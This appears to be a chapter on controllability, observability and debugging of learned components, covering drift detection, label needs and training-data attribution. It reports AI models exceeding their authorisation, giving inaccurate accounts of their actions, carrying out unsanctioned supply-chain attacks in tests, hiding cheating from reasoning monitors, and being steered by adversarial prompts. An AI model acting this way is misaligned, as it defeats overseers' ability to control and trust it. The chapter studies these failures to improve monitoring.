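*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava and colleagues, 2023) applies the control-theory sense of controllability to language models. The initial state x₀ is a given text, the control input u is a short prompt added to it, and the output y is the text the model produces next. The reachable set R(x₀) contains every output y that some prompt u can make the model produce from x₀. A limit on the prompt's length restricts the control input, as a limit on steering does.

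Bhargava and colleagues derived a bound for self-attention, the operation through which a transformer combines information from different tokens. Self-attention computes a weighted average over the tokens, so a few added tokens can shift the result only so far. A simplified case with a single number per token shows the principle. Suppose the given text has 90 tokens, each with weight 1 and value 0, and each prompt token can have a weight of at most 3 and a value of at most 1. With k prompt tokens, the average is at most

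3k / (3k + 90)

Ten tokens can raise it to only 0.25, and reaching 0.5 takes 30. In a real model, the limits on weights and values depend on the fitted parameters. The bound is a necessary condition for reachability, so an output that violates it is unreachable, but one that satisfies it may still be unreachable. The bound also covers only one self-attention operation, whereas a language model stacks many of them with other operations in between.

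In experiments, the researchers took passages from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of up to 10 tokens that would make the model continue with the token that actually came next. They succeeded more than 97 per cent of the time. The search can miss prompts that work, so this figure is a lower limit on how often such a prompt exists.

*Taming AI Bots* (2023) calls a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting input makes the model produce it with probability close to 1 within a fixed number of steps. Without this probability threshold, every well-trained model would count as controllable, because it produces any meaningful sentence with some probability above zero. Controllability also depends on how the user can intervene. A user who can choose only the first token can make very few sentences nearly certain, while one who can keep adding text during the conversation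 has many more ways to steer the model.

### Why reaching good outputs does not exclude bad ones

One working prompt is enough to show that a model can produce a desired output, but showing that it cannot produce an undesired one requires a claim about every prompt that anyone could enter. The first result is little evidence for the second and may even be evidence against it, because if a model responds strongly to short prompts, an attacker can steer it in the same way a user can.

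Bhargava and colleagues concluded that measures based on likelihood cannot guarantee that an output is unreachable, even if the model almost never produces it. The probability of an output describes the model's behaviour after one particular text, and a prompt changes that text.

Sampling can formally estimate how often any generative model produces an undesired output, even if nobody can inspect the model's parameters. As with the simulated drone flights, a million random prompts without one undesired output would put the rate at no more than about 3 in a million. This may be enough for ordinary use. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. If the tester drew uniformly from these, the result would still allow for about 3 × 10⁴¹ prompts that produce the undesired output, and an attacker needs only one. A bound like the one for self-attention could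 exclude an output for all prompts, but it would have to cover the whole model.

Developers can also restrict the inputs or block some of the outputs. For example, if an agent has no password for the payment system and cannot obtain one elsewhere, a payment through that system is unreachable whatever the prompt. This restriction depends on ordinary access control, which engineers can inspect, rather than on the model's behavior.

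Language model researchers also use "controllability" in another sense. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *From Interpretability to Control*, reviewed 144 papers from six years of a workshop on trustworthy language processing. They describe a recent shift towards controllability, by which they mean whether people can constrain a model's behaviour under adversarial conditions. A high score for following instructions does not show that people can prevent a model from producing particular outputs under those conditions.

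### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of authorisation

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, largely because the model did not stay within its instructions. It had been due for release in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests, the model also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

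OpenAI calls the first problem one of scope authorisation. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. The press accounts give no failure rate or threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short.

Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was tested in simulated computer networks by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, in which an attacker compromises software that the target relies on, in 29.2 per cent of runs. The rate was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and zero for the still older GPT-5.5. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra carried on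 even though its instructions stated that anything not listed was out of scope. It sometimes identified an action as out of scope in its written reasoning, then went ahead anyway.

The comparison between models is informative, but the percentages depend on the test. The institute ran the model without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. The zero for GPT-5.5 comes from a smaller set of tests. If that set contained 50 runs, for example, the true rate could still be nearly 6 per cent.

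A scope test of this kind measures how often a model takes unauthorised actions when given certain tasks, tools and instructions. It does not establish which actions an attacker could cause with a different prompt, or whether an operator could stop the model in time.

The rate is also incomplete without a measure of useful work, because an agent that gives up immediately never exceeds its authority. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what OpenAI calls model laziness, the tendency to stop before a task is complete, and Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope. Suppose one agent completes 60 per cent of its tasks and never leaves its scope, while another completes 70 per cent within its scope and exceeds it in a further 20 per cent. The second does more authorised work, but many users would choose the first. Developers would need to publish both rates for users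 to make that choice.

Scope tests are more useful when combined with the intervention measure. If an agent exceeds its scope in 1 per cent of runs and operators intervene too late in 3 per cent of those, then about 3 runs in 10,000 end with an unauthorised action that nobody stopped in time. But the 3 per cent must be measured in runs where the agent exceeded its scope, because an agent that misreports its actions delays detection in those runs. A drill with an agent that reports its actions accurately would understate how often operators intervene too late.

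## Observability of learned components

In the takeover example, each step before someone noticed the camera failure used up part of the steering margin. How soon anyone can notice a failure, and whether they can at all, depends on the measurements. In control theory, two states are indistinguishable if they produce the same measurements for every sequence of inputs. A system is unobservable if it has two different indistinguishable states. Kalman's rank test checks for such pairs in linear systems. The definition doesn't require matrices, so it also applies to a camera model with no output matrix C. To prove that a condition is unobservable, one only needs to find two situations that differ in that condition but leave the same record.

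### A constant camera bias

Suppose the camera model always adds the same error b, so that x̂(t) = x(t) + b, with positive numbers to the left of the lane centre. The vehicle's log contains the estimates and the steering commands, but neither x nor b. Replacing x by x̂ − b in the equation of motion gives

x̂(t+1) = 1.2 x̂(t) + u(t) − 0.2 b

Everything here except b is in the log, so an engineer can compute b from two successive estimates:

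b = 5 · (1.2 x̂(t) + u(t) − x̂(t+1))

If the bias is 30 cm and the vehicle starts at the centre, the first estimate is 30 cm, so the controller steers by −21. The vehicle moves 21 cm to the right, and the next estimate is 9 cm. The formula gives 5 · (36 − 21 − 9) = 30, the correct bias.

The bias leaves a trace because the outward drift depends on the vehicle's true position. If the growth factor is 1 instead of 1.2, there is no drift, and the same substitution gives

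x̂(t+1) = x̂(t) + u(t)

The bias no longer appears. The table compares two vehicles without drift. One has an accurate camera model and starts 30 cm left of centre, while the other has a 30 cm bias and starts at the centre.

| Step | Estimate in both vehicles (cm) | True position without bias (cm) | True position with bias (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | −21 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.7 | −27.3 |
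| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −29.2 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −30.0 |

The two logs stay identical forever. The biased vehicle settles 30 cm to the right of the centre, where its estimate is zero, so its controller does not steer. Kalman's test gives the same result. If b is treated as a second state variable that never changes, then with a growth factor of 1.2, C = (1, 1) and CA = (1.2, 1) are independent, so b is observable. With a growth factor of 1, both are (1, 1), and b is unobservable.

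The system passes the rank test with a growth factor of either 1.2 or 1.01, but in practice b is much harder to estimate accurately with 1.01. If each estimate also has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 cm, a single calculation of b with a factor of 1.2 is off by about 39 cm, and averaging over 100 steps reduces this to 0.6 cm. With a factor of 1.01, the formula multiplies by 100 instead of 5, so a single calculation is off by about 7 m, and the average over 100 steps is still off by 7 cm.

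The calculation also assumes that nothing else pushes the vehicle. A steady crosswind that moves it 6 cm to the right at each step can produce exactly the same log as a camera bias of 30 cm. In both cases the estimate settles at −12 cm and the formula gives a bias of 30 cm, but the vehicle is actually 12 cm to the right of the centre in the crosswind and 42 cm to the right with the camera bias. Only a further measurement, such as an accurate satellite position, can distinguish the two cases.

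### When the correct answers change but the inputs do not

A classifier that handles unrelated cases has no equation of motion linking one case to the next. Suppose a bank's model predicts from income, debts and occupation whether an applicant will repay a loan. Interest rates then rise, and people with the same details default twice as often as before. If the new applications look just like the old ones, the model's inputs, predictions and confidence scores all stay the same, even though more predictions are wrong.

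Machine-learning researchers call this concept drift. P(X) is the distribution of the inputs, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each correct answer given the input. Unlabelled data come from P(X), and everything the model computes from them is a function of X. If only P(Y|X) changes, the distribution of the unlabelled data stays the same, so no statistic calculated from them can detect the change. A test that raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of normal months will still raise an alarm in 5 per cent of months after the change, however many applications it examines.

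A classifier can lose most of its accuracy without any visible change in its unlabelled data. For example, if a yes-or-no classifier is right 95 per cent of the time and the correct answer for every input then reverses, its accuracy falls to 5 per cent.

Real changes usually affect the model's inputs too. A rise in interest rates probably also changes who applies, and the bank may notice that. But the size of the change in applications does not determine how much accuracy the model has lost.

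### Recovering the state when some sensors are wrong

Additional sensors can distinguish states that a single sensor cannot, provided that enough of them work. Suppose that up to q sensors in a linear system with known equations are corrupted and may report any values, and that nobody knows which ones. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi showed in 2014 that the state can be recovered if and only if the system remains observable after the removal of any 2q sensors.

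The factor of 2 arises because a corrupted sensor can make two states indistinguishable. Suppose two states would produce the same readings on all but two sensors, and one of those sensors gives the reading expected in the first state while the other gives the reading expected in the second. If one sensor is corrupted, it could be either of these, so the readings are consistent with both states. For example, if the lane-keeping vehicle has two cameras and one reads 0 while the other reads 30 cm, there is no way to tell which is right. With three cameras, the two that agree must be right if at most one is wrong.

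However, the number of corrupted sensors a system can tolerate depends on what its sensors measure as well as how many it has. The trolley from the first section needs a position sensor, because its position cannot be determined from its speed alone. With one position sensor and ten speed sensors, it cannot tolerate even one corrupted sensor, since that might be the position sensor. It needs three position sensors to tolerate one corrupted sensor.

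Trying every possible set of corrupted sensors takes too long when there are many sensors, so Fawzi and colleagues also proposed a faster method based on convex optimisation. For learned components, the harder problem is justifying a value for q. Three camera models trained on the same images may all follow the old lane marking at roadworks. Their estimates then agree but are all 40 cm off, which violates the assumption that at most one is wrong.

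### Telemetry

In software engineering, observability is how well people can work out what a running program is doing from its telemetry: logs (records of events), metrics (numbers tracked over time) and traces (the path of a single request through the parts of a system). Telemetry suits programs that crash, slow down or return error codes when they fail, but a learned component can return a wrong answer on time and without an error message.

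Murphy and Underwood, in *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, describe how checks designed for ordinary services can mislead engineers who reuse them on machine-learned models. Operators often test an ordinary service by sending it a fixed request and comparing the reply with the expected one. If the question is how many legs humans have and the expected answer is "two", a better model may add that some people have one leg or none, and the check will flag that answer as a deviation. Response times are also hard to judge, because summarising hundreds of pages should take longer than deciding on an insurance application.

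Another common precaution is to send a small share of traffic to a new version and increase it gradually. Murphy and Underwood see two difficulties with this. A model's behaviour depends on what its users do, so gathering enough evidence may take longer than the release schedule allows. Several models also often run at once and affect each other, which leaves no stable baseline for comparison.

The telemetry also has to record which version of the system was running. The provider of a hosted model can change the weights, system prompt or safety filters without changing the model's name, so a company that uses the model may get a different system two hours later. Without a version number that covers all three, the company cannot tell whether a change in the answers comes from its own inputs or from the provider.

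### Tests for distribution shift

Since labels are often missing, many teams monitor the inputs and outputs instead and compare recent data with a reference sample. A common choice for a single number, such as the brightness of an image, is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each possible value, it compares the share of each sample that lies below that value, and it takes the largest difference, D. With n values in each sample, D is significant at the 5 per cent level if it exceeds about

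1.36 · √(2/n)

The threshold is 0.19 with 100 images in each sample, so quite large changes can go unnoticed. With a million images in each, it falls to 0.0019, and a fleet of vehicles would trigger an alarm whenever the evenings got slightly darker, even if this didn't affect the camera model. The formula also assumes that the images are independent, which images from the same journey are not.

Running more tests produces more false alarms. A team that tests 100 inputs every day at the 5 per cent level can expect about five false alarms a day even if nothing has changed. Testing each input at the 0.05 per cent level instead limits false alarms to about one day in 20, but the tests then need more data to detect a real change.

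An image has too many pixels to test each one separately, so engineers test a summary. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared several summaries in 2019 and got the best results overall by testing the outputs of an already trained classifier. This test has the same weakness as a detector of novel objects. If the camera model ignores the colour of lane markings, its outputs will not change when roadworks introduce yellow ones.

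A statistically significant result shows that the data have changed, but the change may not matter. The camera model might be just as accurate in the darker evenings, so engineers need an estimate of its accuracy to decide whether to intervene.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data. Each gets around the indistinguishability problem by assuming that a specific relation has stayed the same.

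The simplest way to estimate accuracy is to average the model's confidence. If the model is calibrated, 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are correct, and its average confidence equals its expected accuracy. For example, if a calibrated classifier has 98 per cent confidence on each of 800 images and 70 per cent on each of another 200, its expected accuracy is 92.4 per cent. If fog changes the split to 500 and 500, the estimate falls to 84 per cent. But this new estimate is correct only if the model is still calibrated in fog, and Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that calibration tends to get worse as data differ more from the training data.

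Reweighting assumes that P(Y|X) is unchanged and that only the mix of inputs differs. Suppose the camera model's estimate is within 5 cm on 98 per cent of dry roads and 80 per cent of wet ones. With 90 per cent dry roads in the test set, its accuracy is 96.2 per cent. If a rainy month lowers the share of dry roads to 60 per cent, its estimated accuracy falls to 90.8 per cent. Reweighting cannot estimate accuracy on snow if the test set contained none, because there is no measured accuracy to reweight.

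Other methods assume that each class still looks the same but has become more or less common. Lipton, Wang and Smola developed one in 2018. Suppose a medical classifier flags 80 per cent of sick patients and 5 per cent of healthy ones. If a share p of the patients is sick, the classifier flags a share

0.8 p + 0.05 (1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.75 p

Suppose a classifier flags 80 per cent of sick patients and 5 per cent of healthy ones. When 5 per cent of patients are sick, it flags 8.75 per cent of all patients, and its accuracy is 94.25 per cent. If it now flags 20 per cent of all patients and those two rates haven't changed, then 20 per cent of patients are sick, and its accuracy has fallen only to 92 per cent.

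The 20 per cent flag rate could also come from a new scanner that produces images in which healthy patients look ill. If 5 per cent of patients are still sick and the classifier still flags 80 per cent of them, it must be flagging about 17 per cent of healthy patients, which makes its accuracy 83 per cent. Nobody can tell an outbreak from a bad scanner by the flag rate alone, but a doctor could by examining a few of the flagged patients.

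Garg and colleagues proved in 2022 that, without assumptions about the distribution shift, identifying a model's accuracy on unlabelled data is as hard as identifying the best possible predictor for those data. No label-free method therefore works in general without such assumptions. A label-free estimate should be reported with its assumption, just as a measured accuracy should be reported with its operating conditions.

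The lane-keeping vehicle has a further check that most classifiers lack, because its equation of motion predicts the next estimate. If x̂(t+1) suddenly differs from 1.2 x̂(t) + u(t) by 100 cm, something is wrong, and no label is needed to detect it. The check works well for abrupt errors, but slow or constant errors are easily confused with the effects of wind or a sloping road.

### How many labels it takes, and how late they arrive

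When labels are available, the required number depends mainly on the size of the fall in accuracy that engineers want to detect. Let p₀ be the known earlier accuracy and p₁ the lower accuracy. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level that has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall, the number of labelled cases is about

n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The factor 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. For a fall from 95 to 90 per cent, the numerator is 0.427 + 0.252 and the denominator 0.05. The ratio is about 13.6, and its square is about 185.

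| Accuracy falls from 95% to | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|
| 85% | about 53 |
| 90% | about 185 |
| 93% | about 1,030 |
| 94% | about 3,930 |

These numbers hold only if the cases are independent and the starting accuracy is known exactly. If engineers have to estimate the earlier accuracy from a sample too, they need about 435 labelled cases from each period to detect a fall to 90 per cent. Repeated testing also raises the chance of at least one false alarm, which reaches 93 per cent over a year for a team that runs a fresh test every week at the 5 per cent level.

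It matters which cases people label. Suppose 2 per cent of the images show snow, and the camera model's accuracy on them collapses from 95 to 50 per cent. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.9 percentage points, so engineers who label images at random need almost 5,000 labels to detect the problem. A dozen labelled images of snowy roads would usually be enough. (Showing that a rare failure stays below a stated rate takes far more cases.)

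Labels can also arrive too late to be very useful. If the bank records a default after three months of missed payments and learns the outcome of 20 loans a day, it needs at least three months and nine days to collect 185 outcomes. Paying people to label cases sooner works for images of roads but not for loans, because nobody can know yet whether the borrower will default.

Sometimes the model's own decisions prevent a case from ever being labelled. A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A model that blocks suspicious card payments likewise removes the evidence of whether they were fraudulent. One remedy is to make predictions for a small random sample of cases but not act on those predictions. A payment company that does this for 1 per cent of its 10,000 daily payments gets 100 labelled cases a day once the outcomes are known, but it has to let some fraud through.

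### What teams monitor

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus-group sessions held to find out what people who run such systems record. The 37 participants were practitioners from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. They described incidents they had dealt with, and the researchers noted which information the practitioners had used.

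Teams tracked the distribution of their models' predictions in six of the seven sessions and the inputs that reached the model in five. Business outcomes, such as sales or prevented losses, came up in four sessions, and tracking accuracy when feedback was available came up in three. The more common signals are generally less direct evidence of whether the model is right, but predictions and inputs are available immediately.

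Many of the failures that teams described came from broken data supplies rather than subtle changes in the world, and simple signals often revealed them. One team noticed that its model was handling far fewer cases than usual and found that an input had stopped arriving. Another expected about 5 per cent of predictions to be positive and would treat a jump to 20 per cent as a clear sign of a problem. But one team took a few months to notice that a filter had been discarding a quarter of its data.

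Deciding whether a change mattered was harder. Participants said that their metrics fluctuate naturally, and they often asked business analysts whether a sales campaign or other event could explain a shift. Splitting the data into groups sometimes helped. A national holiday should affect customers in one country, but in one incident the predictions changed in every group, though in different ways. This suggested an internal fault, which turned out to be an outage in a system that supplied the model. The team that described this incident also reduced false alarms by reacting only when several signals appeared together, such as missing inputs and a change in predictions.

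Some teams set aside cases where they made predictions but did not act on them. Others could not, because of regulation or the risk to the business. In two sessions, participants had written rules for what the data or predictions should look like. In five, they relied at least partly on colleagues to notice and report strange outputs.

Leest and colleagues recorded what people said about their work and did not examine dashboards or incident reports. Four of the seven sessions were with teams at an early stage of monitoring. The study is therefore better evidence of which signals people find useful than of how common each practice is. Murphy and Underwood report that half of the respondents to a 2024 survey by the Institute of Ethical AI and Machine Learning did not monitor their models' performance in production.

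### What two literature reviews found

Two reviews by largely the same researchers cover the published methods. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) analysed 100 formal publications and 36 blogs, white papers and similar sources. It found that model performance and drift had received much more attention, and had more mature tools, than fairness and other aspects of responsible use.

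Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) asked a narrower question in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*. They included 94 sources on systems in use, and 57 of these were informal, mostly the websites of monitoring tools. The earlier review covers a broader literature, so the 2026 review does not supersede it. The researchers selected their sources differently, so the two reviews together do not show a trend.

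The later review is more useful for judging whether monitoring works. Of its 94 sources, 78 present a method or tool. Forty-five of these had no formal evaluation, 24 had been tested on stored data or in controlled studies, and only nine had been evaluated in live use. Some vendors instead publish usage figures, such as 10 billion monitored predictions. Such a figure is evidence that the software can handle the volume, but it doesn't measure how many failures the software missed.

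Only two of the 94 sources monitored concept drift, whereas changes in the inputs were among the properties monitored most often. This fits the indistinguishability argument, since input changes can be detected without labels. Researchers have studied concept drift much more than these two sources suggest, but the review excluded methods with no link to practitioners or real deployments. The sources also offered more help with drift than with missing labels. Nine reported difficulty measuring drift or telling it apart from normal variation, and 18 offered help with this. Fifteen reported missing labels as a problem, and eight offered help, mainly through substitute measures.

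Naveed and colleagues recommend checking those substitutes against the truth whenever it becomes available. In the lane-keeping example, engineers could label some of the images that triggered an alarm and some that did not. If they label only the first group, they learn how many alarms were false but not how many failures the monitor missed.

The evidence is thinnest for systems like the vehicle. Only one of the 94 sources dealt with models running on local devices, where data is harder to collect and store than on central servers. No source covered a whole system, from incoming data to the effects on users, and this gap also makes it harder to trace a detected failure to its cause.

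### Activations and written reasoning as measurements

Engineers can also take measurements inside a learned component. The camera model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, before it returns x̂. A probe is a small model, often linear, trained to predict some property from the activations, such as whether the road is wet.

Activations can reveal differences between models that behave alike. Of the two camera models described earlier, one follows the lane marking and the other follows the kerb. Their outputs are the same until the vehicle reaches roadworks, but their activations may differ long before that.

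A model's activations cannot reveal anything about the world that the input image does not contain, because the model computes them from the image and its fixed weights. If the correct answers change but the inputs do not, the activations stay the same, so probes cannot detect concept drift.

A probe can be accurate on test images without being a valid measurement. Wet roads are often dark, so a probe for wetness may respond to darkness instead. Testers can check this with images of dark, dry roads and bright, wet ones. A flexible probe may also learn the task itself instead of detecting something the model already represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) suggested training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels as a comparison. If it learns those almost as well, high accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about what the model represents.

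Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the information is present. To test whether the camera model uses it, engineers can shift the activations along the probe's wetness direction and see whether x̂ changes as it does on wet roads.

Probes for rare events can also raise mostly false alarms, even when their error rates are low. Suppose one case in 10,000 is dangerous, and a probe detects 99 per cent of dangerous cases but also flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. Among a million cases, it correctly flags 99 and wrongly flags almost 10,000, so about 99 per cent of its alarms are false. Such a probe may still be useful for choosing which cases people should review, but not for shutting the system down automatically.

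Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text can contain information that the final output does not, such as GPT-6 Astra's notes that an action was out of scope. But a chain of thought is also an output of the model, and it can leave out what determined the answer.

Experimenters can test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what caused its answer by introducing a cause they control. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and selected the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in about 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in about 39 per cent.

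How much a model's written reasoning reveals depends partly on whether the model needs it to complete the task. A hint can change an answer without any written reasoning, but the model may be unable to do a long calculation without writing down the steps. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to evade a monitor when the task required written reasoning. Training can weaken this safeguard. In 2025 experiments by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, models penalised for writing about cheating learned to cheat without writing about it.

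The monitor that reads a model's reasoning also needs testing. In the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed in 2026, the only technique for evaluating reasoning was to use another language model. To test such a monitor, developers can plant known violations among ordinary runs and measure how many it catches and how often it raises a false alarm. They have to repeat the test for each new model, and OpenAI's report of reduced monitorability in September 2026 suggests that the results can get worse.

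## Finding and repairing faults in learned components

After an alarm shows that something is wrong, engineers still have to find the cause and remove it. Debugging ordinary software means reproducing the failure, locating the fault, repairing it, and then confirming the repair. For the infusion pump in the first section, a programmer would enter a weight in pounds to reproduce the wrong dose, trace it to the mistyped conversion factor, correct that number, and rerun the calculation along with the older tests.

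This works because the program gives the same result each time, the fault is at a specific place in the code, the correction affects only calculations that use the factor, and everyone agrees on the right dose. A learned component may lack all these advantages. *Landscape of Debuggability in Machine Learning for Systems*, an essay on models that help run computer systems, says that being hard to debug is a major reason so few of these models reach production.

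Suppose the lane-keeping vehicle also has a sign reader, a learned classifier that recognises speed-limit signs. Its developers trained it on 50,000 labelled images, and it reads 98 per cent of test images correctly. One evening it misreads an electronic 30 sign as 80.

### Reproducing the failure

If the vehicle stored the image, engineers can run it through the same version of the model in the office. If the model outputs 80 again, the fault is probably in the model or in the code that prepares its input. If it outputs 30, the cause is probably a difference between the vehicle and the office, such as a program that resizes images differently. If the image wasn't stored, engineers can only photograph the sign again and hope that the light is similar.

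When a component can give different answers to the same input, reproducing a fault means estimating how often it occurs. If a language model fails on a prompt in 5 per cent of runs, engineers need 59 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure. After a repair, they need 59 runs without a failure to claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is now below 5 per cent.

Some failures occur during training, for example when a network's accuracy never rises. Reproducing them can require the original data, library versions and hardware, and bug reports often omit these details. *RepGen* (Shah, Rahman and Khomh, 2026) describes a tool that searches a project's code for the missing context, writes a script to trigger the bug, runs it, and asks a language model whether the result matches the report. The tool reproduced 85 of 106 real bugs (80 per cent), while the best language model without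 it reproduced about 60 per cent. In a controlled study with 27 developers, it cut the time to reproduce a bug by 56.8 per cent.

The tool cannot recreate private data or special hardware. Its final verdict can also be wrong, especially for bugs that produce no error message. In one example, a program replaced invalid values in its input but then passed the original input to the network. The program did not crash, so the script had to check the network's input.

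### When a wrong output is a bug

A wrong speed limit can have several origins, which call for different repairs.

| Origin | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in code | The vehicle's software swaps the red and blue channels of the image | Correct the program |
| Fault in data | Annotators labelled electronic 30 signs as 80 | Correct the labels and retrain |
| Wrong objective | Training penalises reading 30 as 80 no more than reading 30 as 20 | Change the loss and retrain |
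| Error within the expected rate | Mud covers half of the digit 3 | None in the model; the rest of the vehicle has to tolerate the error |

A fleet that reads a million signs a day with 98 per cent accuracy makes 20,000 mistakes a day, too many to investigate individually. A workable rule is to call a wrong output a bug if engineers can identify a mistake in the code, data or objective that produced it, or if it belongs to a recognisable group of cases whose error rate exceeds the requirement. Whether a misread electronic sign is a bug therefore depends partly on what the developers promised. Poor accuracy on electronic signs is compatible with a promise of 98 per cent accuracy over all signs, but not with a promise of 98 per cent for every type of sign.

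Some mistakes are unacceptable even at the lowest error rate a learned model can achieve. Misreading a 30 speed limit sign as 80 near a school may be one of them. If so, the remedy is a safeguard outside the model, such as a map of speed limits.

The labels used to test a component may also be wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in 2021 that an average of at least 3.3 per cent of the test labels in ten widely used datasets were mistaken. If a component's measured error rate is 2 per cent, wrong test labels could account for much of it. The libraries used for training can also miscalculate without crashing. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) notes that no universal test exists for such faults, because the correct result depends on the function, the data and the context.

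### Searching for groups of inputs with many errors

To find out whether the misread sign is an isolated case, engineers can look for slices, which are groups of inputs that share a few recorded attributes, such as "electronic sign, at night". *Landscape of Debuggability* describes three ways to search for them. Clustering groups similar images, but someone then has to work out what each group has in common. A decision tree splits the test set by attributes, so its slices have readable descriptions but cannot overlap. An exhaustive search tries single attributes, then pairs, then longer combinations, and tests each slice for a significant difference. It can find overlapping slices but requires the most computation.

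Suppose the test set has 10,000 images, 60 of them of electronic signs, and the model misreads 15 of those 60. At its overall error rate, the model would misread about one of them, so chance is not a credible explanation.

A slice found by a long search is weaker evidence, because searching many slices produces false alarms, just as running many drift tests does. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 9,920 slices defined by up to three of them, and about 500 would look significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. Engineers therefore need to check a suspicious slice on images not used in the search. They also need to have recorded the right attributes. If nobody noted which signs were electronic, neither the tree nor the exhaustive search can find that group.

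### Tracing an output to training data

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. The direct test is to delete an example, retrain and see what changes, but doing this for each of 50,000 training images would take 50,000 training runs. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the effect of deleting an example without retraining.

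Training looks for parameters θ that minimise the average loss over n examples. At the minimum, the slopes of the individual losses cancel out. Deleting an example z upsets this balance, and the parameters move by approximately

Δθ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the slope of the loss on z with respect to the parameters, and H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average loss. The loss on the misread image z* then changes by

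Δℓ(z*) ≈ (1/n) ∇ℓ(z*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

A negative value means that deleting z would reduce the loss on the misread image, which makes z a suspect.

A model with one parameter shows where the approximation fails. The model estimates the speed limit at one spot from ten labels, using the loss ½(z − θ)², so the best estimate is the average label and H is 1. If nine labels are 30 and one is wrongly 80, the estimate is 35. The formula gives the wrong label an influence of (35 − 80)/10 = −4.5, so it predicts an estimate of 30.5 after the deletion, close to the true value of 30. If five labels are wrongly 80, the estimate is 55. Adding up the five influences predicts 42.5 after their deletion, but the true value is still 30. The formula thus underestimates the effect of removing a large group. Labelling mistakes often come in groups, because one annotator or program repeats the same mistake.

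Influence functions also require a lot of computation. For a network with 10 million parameters, the matrix H has 10¹⁴ entries, so researchers approximate it rather than write it out. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, but they still had to compute a slope for every training text they considered.

Koh and Liang's estimates agreed closely with actual retraining for a linear classifier. For deep networks, Basu, Pope and Feizi found in 2021 that the estimates were often wrong and that their quality depended on the network's depth, width and training. Part of the problem is that churn between training runs often outweighs the effect of one image. Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that for neural networks the formula approximates the effect of deleting an example while keeping the network close to its present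 weights and predictions, rather than the effect of retraining from scratch.

Later tests therefore use groups of examples. Park and colleagues (2023), for instance, retrained a model on many random subsets of its training data. They predicted an output for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of its examples, then computed the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs across subsets. This is a better test because the effects are larger than the random variation, but it takes many training runs.

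For debugging, the scores only need to be good enough to direct a search. In the road-sign example, suppose engineers inspect the 50 training images with the most harmful estimated influence and find that 34 show electronic 30 signs labeled 80. They then check all 400 electronic 30 signs in the training set and find that 120 are labeled 80. The cause is an annotation program that assigned the wrong key to one of the labels.

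At this point the engineers only suspect that the labels are a cause. To test this, they correct the 120 labels and train five new models on the corrected data and five on the uncorrected data for comparison. If the models trained on the corrected data misread 2 to 4 per cent of newly photographed electronic signs and the others misread 22 to 27 per cent, the labels were the main cause.

### Explanations of the model's decision

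Engineers can also look for the cause inside the model. A common method highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. If the background is highlighted instead of the sign, the model may have learned a coincidental pattern in its training data.

Adebayo and colleagues tested such explanations in 2020 by building image classifiers with known defects. The explanations could reveal reliance on a misleading background, but they did not conclusively identify mislabelled training images. People asked to judge whether a model was defective could not tell from the explanations and relied mainly on the model's predictions. Such a picture would have been little help with the electronic sign, since a model trained on wrong labels may still base its output on the right digits.

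*Landscape of Debuggability* describes MODE, a method that instead looks for the faulty neurons. It attaches a new output layer after each layer of the network in turn, trains only the new layer, and selects the earliest point at which accuracy at least matches the original model's. It then ranks the neurons in the selected layer by the size of their weights to the new output. As with a probe, establishing that a neuron causes the mistake requires changing its activation.

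### Faults in the training program

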